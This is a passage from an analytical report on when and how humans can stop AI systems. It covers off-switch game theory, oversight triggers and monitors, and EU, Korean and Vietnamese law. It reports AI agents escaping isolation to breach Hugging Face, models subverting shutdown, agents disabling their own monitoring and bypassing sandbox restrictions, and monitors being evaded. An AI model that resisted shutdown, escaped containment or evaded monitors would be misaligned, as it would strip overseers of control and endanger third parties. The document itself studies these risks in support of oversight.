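σ²S − |μ|C.

Here S measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. The term |μ|C is the average loss if the person overruled the robot at random. The term σ²S is the value their judgement adds, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is nearly certain about the value of its actions has little reason to wait for a person who makes mistakes. Designers could make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that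 this makes it less useful.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors. They found that the robot's best choice depends on only five quantities: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's reliability in each case. These correspond to p, B, L, f and h, and the proof of their main theorem leads to the same formula as above. (The theorem as printed has a wrong subscript, which the proof corrects.)

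Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that Wängberg and colleagues unrealistically represent a fallible person as someone trying to minimise their own welfare. The objection is fair as a point about psychology, but the calculation still holds because it depends on how often people err, not why. In Benavoli and colleagues' own model, the machine learns what a person wants from the preferences they express. If the person's rationality is limited, the machine remains under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about those wants. That uncertainty gives it a reason to defer, which a machine that computes only a single best guess lacks.

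### When each side knows something the other does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. The person and an AI assistant share a payoff, but each observes only part of the situation. As before, the assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for permission.

The paper's main example is about deleting files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy, which works on version 1.0, or modern, which works on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

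| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 for a person with version 1.0, who should stop it, and +2 for a person with version 2.0, who should allow it. The expected payoff is 1. The pair can do better if the assistant waits when the code is modern but runs legacy code immediately, because the worst result of running legacy code is only −1. The person follows the same rule as before, which now prevents the crash, which has a payoff of −5, and the expected payoff rises to 7/4.

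An assistant working alone could expect only 1/2, so the power to stop adds 5/4, even though the person cannot tell legacy code from modern code. It adds this much because the person knows a fact about their own computer that the assistant doesn't, and the assistant leaves the decision to them when that fact matters most. A person who knows the assistant's policy can also infer that the code is modern when the assistant waits.

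Proposition 4.3 of the paper covers the case where the person's observations are redundant, meaning that they reveal nothing further about the situation given what the assistant has observed. There is then an optimal policy under which the assistant never consults the person, so the power to stop is worth nothing. Consulting the person would do no harm, since waiting carries no penalty in this model and the person could simply approve everything. If the assistant's observations are redundant instead, it can always leave the decision to the person.

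An overseer's doubts are useful only if they reflect something that the system has missed, ignored or misused, which adds a condition to the earlier arithmetic. Suppose a clinician sees a blurrier version of the same scan as a diagnostic tool and has no other information. The clinician may well have doubts more often when the tool is wrong, in which case h exceeds f. But if the tool uses its information perfectly and shares the clinician's aims, it has already held back every output that was bad on balance given the sharper scan. h can then never exceed f by enough to pass the break-even ratio.

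A better-informed person is sometimes consulted less often. In a variant of the example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the person can see only the first digit, the assistant does best to wait every time, and the expected payoff is 1. If the person can see the full number, the assistant does best to wait with only one of the two types of code, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. How often a system asks for permission is therefore a poor measure of how much its overseer contributes.

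Garber and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a single round, a rational person and free human feedback, and that they do not know how common such cases are in practice. This uncertainty affects Proposition 4.3 less than the counterintuitive examples, because the proposition holds throughout the model and not only in selected games.

### When the system itself supplies the evidence

If the machine shares the overseer's aims, it can tell them when to stop it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse operator with no background in robotics. A robot proposes a fast retrieval from a top shelf, but its sensors have detected a failing bracket that the operator cannot see from the floor. She values the retrieval at +430 if it is safe and −840 if it is hazardous. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per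 cent, so she expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and lets the robot proceed.

Suppose the robot asks for oversight only when it has detected a hazard, and the operator knows this. The request raises her estimate of the danger from 30 to 100 per cent, so she stops the retrieval, even if she doesn't know what a shelf bracket is. This gives her a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0. The rule gains an average of 96 per proposal compared with never asking, after allowing for the loss from asking and the possibility that the operator would not mind the risk.

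The operator has to treat the request as evidence. If she treats it as a routine prompt and relies on her original estimate, she approves the retrieval, and the robot has no reason to ask. She may still learn over time that fast retrievals tend to topple stacks, but only by watching it happen. Tong suggests that designers keep requests scarce so that they remain informative, because a system that asks permission for everything would leave the operator with her original estimate of 30 per cent.

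An overseer who does not understand the task can also help by recognising danger. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) simulated a machine crossing a grid with patches of lava that were absent during its training. The simulated overseer did not know where the machine was going, and when it intervened, it chose at random among the moves that avoided the lava. Through repeated play, the machine learned to ask the overseer near lava and the overseer learned to intervene there, and the machine completed its task without any violations. The same approach reduced safety violations in more realistic tasks, such as managing access to a smart lock, but language models played both machine and overseer, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave.

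In both games, the overseer can intervene only after the machine has asked. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to represent settings where forcing a stop is impractical or impossible. They prove that, under certain conditions, if a change towards more autonomy benefits the machine, it cannot leave the human worse off. The main condition is a mathematical link between the human's and the machine's payoffs, which they treat as something designers have to build in. A stop button like the one described in Article 14(4)(e) is meant to work without a request from the system, which matters most when this link is missing.

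### When the system does not share the overseer's aims

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens to results like those of the off-switch game when a machine has the wrong goal. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) In the paper's example, a programming error reverses a sign in the machine's reward function in 10 per cent of cases. In half of these, or 5 per cent of all cases, the machine takes an action worth −50 to the person. These cases alone contribute −2.5 to the average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

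An off switch that the machine can choose to ignore changes nothing, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying would forfeit a large reward. A hard-coded switch works better. The person orders a safe action worth 1, and orders a shutdown if the machine does something else. A working machine follows the first order and a faulty one is switched off, which is worth 0, so the average value is 0.9. The person only has to notice that the machine has disobeyed, which doesn't require evaluating anything it produces.

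The benefit disappears again if the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey tried two remedies. A large reward for shutting down achieves nothing because it makes even the working machine shut down. Compensating the machine for what it would lose by shutting down fails if avoiding the switch brings it even a slight advantage. He concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough for people to verify, and should work despite large errors elsewhere in the system. Similarly, under Recital 73 of the AI Act, systems should have built-in constraints that they cannot override.

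Later papers look for goals that would make a machine accept being switched off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee all the standard conditions for accepting correction across a broad class of environments, including ones where the machine can tamper with its own reward. It proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, with the safety requirements ahead of the task. Benavoli and colleagues likewise give an instruction to shut down absolute priority over the task. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Given these results, it is not safe to assume that real systems share their overseers' aims.

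A system that resists being stopped lowers the hit rate in the stopping formula. With L at 50, the good overseer avoids 0.30 of harm per run and gives up about 0.05 of benefit. If the system evaded five out of six stops in the harmful runs and obeyed in the harmless ones, the gain would vanish, even though the overseer's judgement was as good as before.

A system's warnings also become less reliable when its aims diverge from its overseer's. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the principal's is better off withholding information from her, because she might use it to overrule him. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on related economic theory to argue that a better-informed party can steer someone's choices by revealing facts selectively. If Tong's robot had something to gain from the retrieval, the operator could no longer treat the lack of a warning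 as a sign of safety.

At the same time, this divergence makes the overseer's observations more valuable. Under Proposition 4.3, the less-informed overseer is unnecessary because a better-informed machine with the same aims has already avoided the harm. A machine with different aims may go ahead even when its information predicts the harm. Even a crude sign of danger can then exceed the break-even ratio, provided the system cannot suppress the sign or evade the stop.

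### What overseers know about their own wishes

Someone can know less than a system about almost everything and still know better what they want. The off-switch game depends on this advantage, which Wängberg and colleagues treat as true by definition, even though the machine may process data faster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's wishes might not know a fact about the world that the person knows, and so might choose an action the person knows to be disastrous. The user whose family photos the desktop-cleaning agent removed had both kinds of knowledge, because they knew what the folder contained and how much it mattered to them.

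This advantage is smaller for many of the overseers the AI Act covers, because they act on behalf of other people. An admissions officer who oversees a ranking tool knows what the university wants but may not know what would harm a particular applicant. A doctor may know that a patient dreads surgery and can consider that when deciding how to treat a torn ligament, but it doesn't help the doctor tell whether the ligament is torn.

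## What can show that a system should be stopped without anyone judging its output?

Six kinds of trigger can give an overseer grounds to stop a system whose output they cannot judge. In each case, someone has decided beforehand what would justify a stop, and making that decision usually takes more expertise than acting on it.

| Trigger | What the overseer must know | Who set the limit, and with what expertise | Harms it misses |
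|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard anyone can see | What an injury or accident looks like | Engineers who made a sudden stop reasonably safe | Anything hidden or slow |
| A measurement that passes a preset limit | How to read the gauge and follow the shutdown procedure | Specialists who know where the danger begins | Whatever nobody measures |
| A breach of permissions or assigned scope | What the system may do and what it is doing | Whoever wrote the permissions, knowing what the task needs | Harm done by permitted actions |
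| Reports from people affected | Whether the reports are credible and concern this system | Whoever designed the complaints procedure, relying on what the complainants know | Harm that its victims do not notice or cannot trace |
| An alarm from another AI system | How often the alarm is right | Developers who built and tested the monitor | Harm that the developers did not anticipate |
| A permission that expires unless renewed | Whether the conditions for renewal hold | Whoever chose the conditions and the interval | Harm before the expiry date or after a careless renewal |

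### Visible hazards and preset limits

Anyone may press an escalator's red button because engineers have already worked out whether a sudden stop is safe. Perez considers it generally safe, although a needless stop can injure riders. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the process down in a set order. A visitor who notices a leak should raise the alarm but should not have a button that cuts the power.

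Refineries and chemical plants rely heavily on measurements. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points to their safety instrumented systems, which halt processes when hazardous conditions arise. Typically, a sensor takes a reading, a logic unit compares it with a limit, and a valve closes if the reading is too high. Suppose a vessel can withstand 20 bar, a runaway reaction raises the pressure by 1 bar per second, and the valve takes three seconds to close. The limit then has to be 17 bar or lower. Nobody needs to know any chemistry when the system stops the process, but whoever chose the limit needed to understand the reaction, the vessel and the valve. If they underestimated how fast the pressure can rise, an operator watching the gauge will not discover the mistake in time.

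OpenAI has tried to set a limit of this kind on its models' abilities with the "Critical" threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy on severe risks. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that once a model reaches this threshold, the company has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

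No instrument measures whether a model has reached the Critical level. Outside experts were already saying in late July 2026 that OpenAI might have crossed that threshold. On 7 August, the company determined that its model Astra might be at the Critical level, and on 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold therefore depends more on judgment than on measurement, and it takes much of the expertise that a preset limit is supposed to make unnecessary.

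In mid-August, after a suspected crossing, many jobs involving Astra remained paused, but some training and evaluation continued under OpenAI's strictest security rules.

### Breaches of permission

It is easier to check whether a system has crossed a boundary than to check what it is able to do, provided the boundary is precise. If a system is forbidden to connect to the internet, a single connection is a breach, whatever its purpose.

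In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

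To decide to shut the intruder out, the defenders at Hugging Face needed a clear idea of who was entitled to do what on their own servers. Security engineers build this kind of knowledge into accounts, passwords and access rules. The defenders did not need to know whether the intruder was a person or a machine, or whether it was doing its task well. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the program that graded the agents worked. Hardly anyone at Hugging Face could have guessed this, and it made no difference to the decision.

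This trigger protected Hugging Face, but it gave no information about how to halt the agents at their source. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a shutdown order has to match information about the incident, including where it originates, with the right mechanism. Until OpenAI traced the attack, Hugging Face could not have known which company to tell to switch off its agents.

OpenAI had been in a better position to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that agents had gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. A breach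 can trigger a halt only if someone has arranged to look for it and has decided what to do when it occurs. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School similarly says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that emergency controls depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond.

Writing good permissions also takes skill. If they are too narrow, the system triggers a stop whenever it does something useful that nobody foresaw. If they are too broad, it can do harm without breaching them, as the desktop-cleaning agent did when it removed the family photos.

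### Reports from people affected

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators themselves examine a sample of an agency's activities and look for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms. Under police patrol oversight, legislators spend much of their time on decisions that trouble nobody, and they miss some that do trouble people because they examine only a sample.

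An overseer who cannot judge outputs is poorly placed to search them for errors, but may be able to act when other people report problems. Suppose a bank updates its credit-scoring system and complaints from self-employed applicants triple within a month. The overseer may be unable to tell whether any single score is wrong, but can see that something has changed for one group and can suspend the system while specialists investigate. Complaints can be useful evidence because the people affected know things about their own situation. The applicants know their incomes and debts, and a patient whose knee still gives way weeks after a reassuring scan knows something that the scan did not show.

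These reports arrive after the harm has begun, so they work better for small, recurring harms than for a single disaster. The people affected also have to know that something has happened to them, and a rejected job applicant rarely sees how the system ranked anyone else. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Hugging Face could raise its own alarm because it had people and software watching its servers, but most people whose loan applications are scored by a computer have no similar monitoring.

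Whoever designs the procedure decides how many complaints justify a stop and how hard it is to file one. A threshold based on the number of complaints will tend to favour people who know how to complain.

### Alarms from other AI systems

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its use of AI systems to watch other AI systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

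OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot determine conclusively within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under this rule, an overseer who is unsure stops the system. An overseer who had to prove that something was wrong first would let it run whenever they were unsure. Expertise still helps, mainly because a skilled team can rule out false alarms, while a team that understood nothing would have to pause after every serious alarm. The rule makes sense where one harmful run would be worse than many needless pauses. It works only if the staff apply the standard honestly, and people who want an expensive training run to continue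 have a motive to conclude that the alarm is false.

On 20 September 2026, a month after OpenAI announced the rule, its monitoring caught a breach. A research model working on a question had found a gap in the filtering that should have kept it offline, and had contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Nobody had to judge the model's answer to the research question, because the breach justified the stop even if the answer was correct.

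OpenAI paused training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. Work resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, as Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI has since described a central system for halting such work in *Control Room*. It says the system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how the system works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores recent permissions.

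Those 35 seconds begin only when a person or program gives the order. Under the August targets, the alert and the staff's check could take an hour before that. Monitors can now pause a job when the risk is high enough, without waiting for a human decision. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that training now runs without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

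An overseer can use such an alarm without understanding the model, but somebody has to know how often it catches real problems and how often it goes off without one. Those rates are hard to know when the monitor depends on the model's written account of its reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work by Anthropic, showing that this account does not always reflect a model's actual goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told the magazine that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to keep it small.

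### Permission that runs out

All the triggers so far require somebody or something to notice a problem. An expiring permission avoids this requirement because the system stops unless someone renews the permission. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop operating if none arrived. Control Room uses a similar default. If it fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it controls until it is working again.

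A signal sent automatically every minute to keep a system running guards against losing control of it, but doesn't show that the system is behaving well, because the same signal would keep a harmful system running. To show that, renewing the system's permission to run has to depend on evidence about its behavior. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power.

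Like Aghion and Tirole's principal who withholds approval until the agent supplies proof, the overseer no longer has to find the fault, but someone still has to recognise a poor safety case. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those older industries, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An overseer who can check only that a safety case exists will renew the permission even if its argument is bad.

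The length of the interval also matters. A permission that lasts a year won't expire in time to stop harm that develops in a week, but if it lasts only an hour, overseers are likely to start renewing it out of habit.

### Warning before an agent crosses the line

Some harms come from a sequence of steps that each look acceptable. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) describe an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent reads the customer records, saves some of the data to a file and emails the result to the team as instructed, but the email contains the raw customer data. They call this kind of sequence "safety drift" and built a monitor to predict it.

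The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve hand-written rules assign each combination to one of five risk levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated). An agent that has read a password is at the elevated level, and if it then does something irreversible over the network, it moves to the violated level.

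Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office tasks, which produced 357 recorded runs. They used 285 of these to estimate how often an agent moves from one level to another at the next step. An agent at the safe level stayed there 54 per cent of the time, and one at the mild level went straight to a violation 13 per cent of the time. They modelled the moves as a Markov chain, assuming that the chance of each move depends only on the current level. Applying the estimated chances five times gives the chance of a violation within five steps. From the mild level, this is 46 per cent overall, but 85 per cent in research and communication tasks and less than 5 per cent in system administration and debugging. The monitor raises an alarm when the five-step chance for the agent's type of task exceeds a chosen threshold.

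The authors then compared monitors on the remaining 72 runs, of which 38 ended in a violation.

| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Search for risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model that also sees the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |

On average, SafetyDrift's alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation. The search for risky tools flagged harmless runs more often than harmful ones, so an overseer who stopped the runs it flagged would have done worse than one who stopped runs at random.

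In the earlier example, with harm in one run in a hundred and L at 50, a monitor with SafetyDrift's rates would gain about 0.36 per run, against 0.25 for the overseer who caught 60 per cent of harmful runs. Only about one alarm in 13 would be justified, but stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 2 per cent. If only one run in a thousand did harm, the chance of harm after an alarm would be less than 1 per cent, and stopping at every alarm would lose more than it saved.

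The type of task is also a simpler explanation for the monitor's scores than skilful prediction. All 100 runs of communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 runs of data-handling tasks and 6 of the 157 other runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without looking at anything the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 harmless runs. In a test sample with the same mix of tasks and outcomes, the rule would match the monitor's scores exactly, catching 36 of 38 violations and wrongly flagging 4 of 34 harmless runs. The results therefore do not show that watching the agent's steps detects more violations than knowing the type of task, though watching them may still help an overseer decide when to step in.

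What counts as a violation also depends on the rules. The monitor records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email said, so an agent that had removed every personal detail would still count as a violator. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rates for communication tasks. They call the threshold a policy decision and suggest a more cautious one for a medical agent than for a coding assistant. Someone who only receives the alarm doesn't need to know any of this, but whoever installs the monitor has to decide which files are sensitive, which combinations are dangerous and how many false alarms are tolerable.

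### Harms that leave no trigger

Suppose the diagnostic tool reports an intact ligament when the ligament has torn. The tool read only the scan it was given and used no forbidden connection. The report looks like thousands of correct ones, so a monitor trained to detect theft and sabotage would not flag it. The patient may not complain for months. Almost every trigger above responds to something other than the output's content, so an error in the content alone may not set them off.

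A hospital that cannot judge an AI tool's individual readings can still compare a year of them with what surgeons later found, and suspend the tool if its error rate passes a limit. This would catch an unreliable tool, but not an individual error in time to help the patient. It also requires someone to find out eventually whether the tool was right, so it cannot be used for rejected job applicants, because the employer never learns how they would have performed.

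Gradual change can stay within a limit designed for sudden change. If a university investigates whenever the share of applicants its tool rejects rises by more than two percentage points in a month, a rise of one point a month will add twelve points in a year without triggering an investigation. Comparing each month with a fixed starting point would detect the rise, but someone has to think of doing that. Agents that work for hours or days pose a similar difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment so that it could upload its work to the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. The company concluded that monitoring single actions is no longer enough to follow what such a model is trying to do.

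Reassuring signs can also mislead an overseer. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports that several models refused malicious requests in words but later began to act on them, often starting with harmless-looking steps such as inspecting files. The paper attributes this to software that does not treat a refusal as final, so the agent keeps planning. An overseer who took the refusal to mean the danger had passed would stop watching just before the harmful steps began.

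Some AI agents have also weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026), and some models have resisted being shut down. This is a reason to prefer halt triggers based on evidence the system does not control, such as another company's server logs or a patient's report that a knee still gives way.

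## Who decides in law that the moment to stop has come?

An overseer with a good signal still needs the right to act on it, and someone with a better signal may have no power to stop anything. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, divides the legal side of stopping into four questions:

- Which parts of the system can someone halt, how fast, and with what side effects?
- Who may halt it, and how can others contest the decision?
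- What evidence justifies a halt?
- Whose knowledge counts in reaching and reviewing the decision?

The last two questions differ. A train passenger who sees smoke has enough evidence to pull the alarm and alert the driver, but drivers and controllers decide how and where to halt the train. Perez compares four settings, summarised here.

| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
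| What can someone halt? | The whole machine, at once | The process, in a set order | A train, with effects on others | One part, while others may keep running |
| Who may halt it? | Anyone present | Trained operators, regulators, courts | Passengers raise the alarm, staff check it and act | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operators, each for their own part |
| On what evidence? | A visible danger | Limits in standards and licences | Signs that rulebooks list for each role | Mostly what the firm itself finds sufficient |
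| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Certified experts' and officials' | Passengers' and professionals' | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

There is no single place to halt an AI agent. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, the connections through which it uses tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. Halting the model does not recall instructions it has already issued, and someone can restart the agent's program on another server.

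### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies written mainly to govern AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU AI Act, two South Korean framework acts, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two sets of Chinese rules, and California's AI Transparency Act.

Only the EU Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mostly provide for interrupting a service or someone's use of it. Under the Chinese rules of 2023, for example, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. The Californian act, which concerns labelling, covers businesses that license an AI system and alter it so that it can no longer disclose the origin of its content. The provider must revoke such a business's licence within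 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

The figure of seven in forty somewhat understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the forty entries are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make the figure seven in 28. Several other entries are voluntary standards or company policies. Perez also excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as a Texas rule requiring officials to suspend or restrict an automated vehicle that is not in safe condition, so the survey is better evidence about general AI law than about the law on driverless cars.

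### How the EU AI Act divides the decision

The stop button in Article 14 is for the deployer's overseer. No public authority may press it or order anyone to press it, but other articles give the deployer, the provider, national authorities and the European Commission their own powers and duties to stop a system or take it off the market.

| Article | Who decides | What sets it off | What it can stop |
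|---|---|---|---|
| 26(5) | The deployer | Reason to consider that use according to the instructions may present a risk | The deployer's own use |
| 20 | The provider | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | The system, which the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall |
| 79 | The national market surveillance authority | A finding that the system breaches the Act | The system's availability and, through a recall, its use |
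| 82 | The same authority | A finding that a high-risk system presents a risk although it complies | Whatever has to stop for the risk to end |
| 93 | The European Commission | Its own discretion | The availability of a general-purpose model |

Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on sale, can also act against a system already in use, mainly because the Act defines a recall to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use. Under Article 79, the authority first orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, and imposes its own measures only if the operator fails to act. Providers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 in certain other grave cases. These periods are better suited to recalling a faulty product than to handling an emergency.

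Article 82 lets the authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still poses a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. Perez gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed most of the duties that these systems would have to comply with.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks and often underlies other companies' systems. The request is binding in practice because a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission's AI Office when it suspects a specific risk at EU level, but the panel cannot demand access to a model or require anyone to act on its warning.

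The duty to act can also move away from the firm best able to fulfill it. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider under Article 25. Article 20 then applies to that company, even though the original developer may still run the underlying model. The developer must give the new provider information and technical access, but Perez notes that the Act requires this help for proving compliance and does not mention stopping the system.

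### A deployer who judges by the provider's instructions

If a hospital uses the tool that reads knee scans, Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the hospital has reason to consider that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay.

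Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, because the party that has to stop also decides whether the condition for stopping has arisen. The Act gives the hospital no independent means of finding the risk. The hospital's duty covers dangers that remain when everyone follows the instructions, which are the dangers the instructions are least likely to describe. A provider that knows the tool fails on blurred scans can warn the hospital not to use them. But if the provider has not noticed that the tool also misses tears in patients who have had earlier surgery, the instructions give the hospital no reason to look for missed tears in those patients.

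Airlines also depend on manufacturers, but they have their own engineers and flight data. They must report certain safety events, and independent investigators examine accidents. Perez argues that AI deployers have no comparable check on what the provider tells them, since they cannot inspect the model and regulators are only starting to learn how to evaluate one.

The argument is a strong criticism of the Act, but it does not show that every deployer is helpless. A hospital, for example, can still track the tool's error rate, although Article 26(5) does not clearly require it to.

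"Self-judging" also overstates the deployer's freedom. Article 20 applies to providers that "consider or have reason to consider" that a system breaches the Act. "Consider" already covers actual belief, so "have reason to consider" presumably adds firms that had the evidence but failed to draw the conclusion. If the phrase has the same meaning in Article 26(5), a hospital that ignored a series of missed tears would be in breach even if it sincerely trusted the tool. An authority could establish the breach afterwards, but the hospital still decides at the time whether to stop.

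A hospital that suspends the tool protects only its own patients. Other hospitals continue to use it until they notice the fault themselves or the provider or an authority intervenes. Patients can complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. Perez thinks this is sensible for most individual disputes, since someone who has been refused a loan wants a new decision rather than a halt to the model. But it leaves patients with less power to halt the tool than train passengers have to halt a train.

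Perez proposes three changes to give deployers' knowledge more weight. Deployers would receive the documentation of the provider's tests, which the provider now has to show only to authorities. They would report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, rather than to the provider first. And if a deployer supplied credible evidence of a reason to stop, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

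### Triggers in the hands of officials

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown when necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. An official needs no knowledge of AI to recognise some of these dangers, such as a machine moving towards a crowd. The provision does not cover discrimination or financial loss.

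Under the same act, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an official could request a shutdown from a company that cannot carry it out. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no dedicated organisation exists to use it. South Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a firm to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The newer act also provides for funding research into implementing the older act's emergency shutdown, which suggests that the function is not ready for use.

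The main trigger in Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, is a "serious incident". When one occurs, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also demand a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the firm to fail in these duties.

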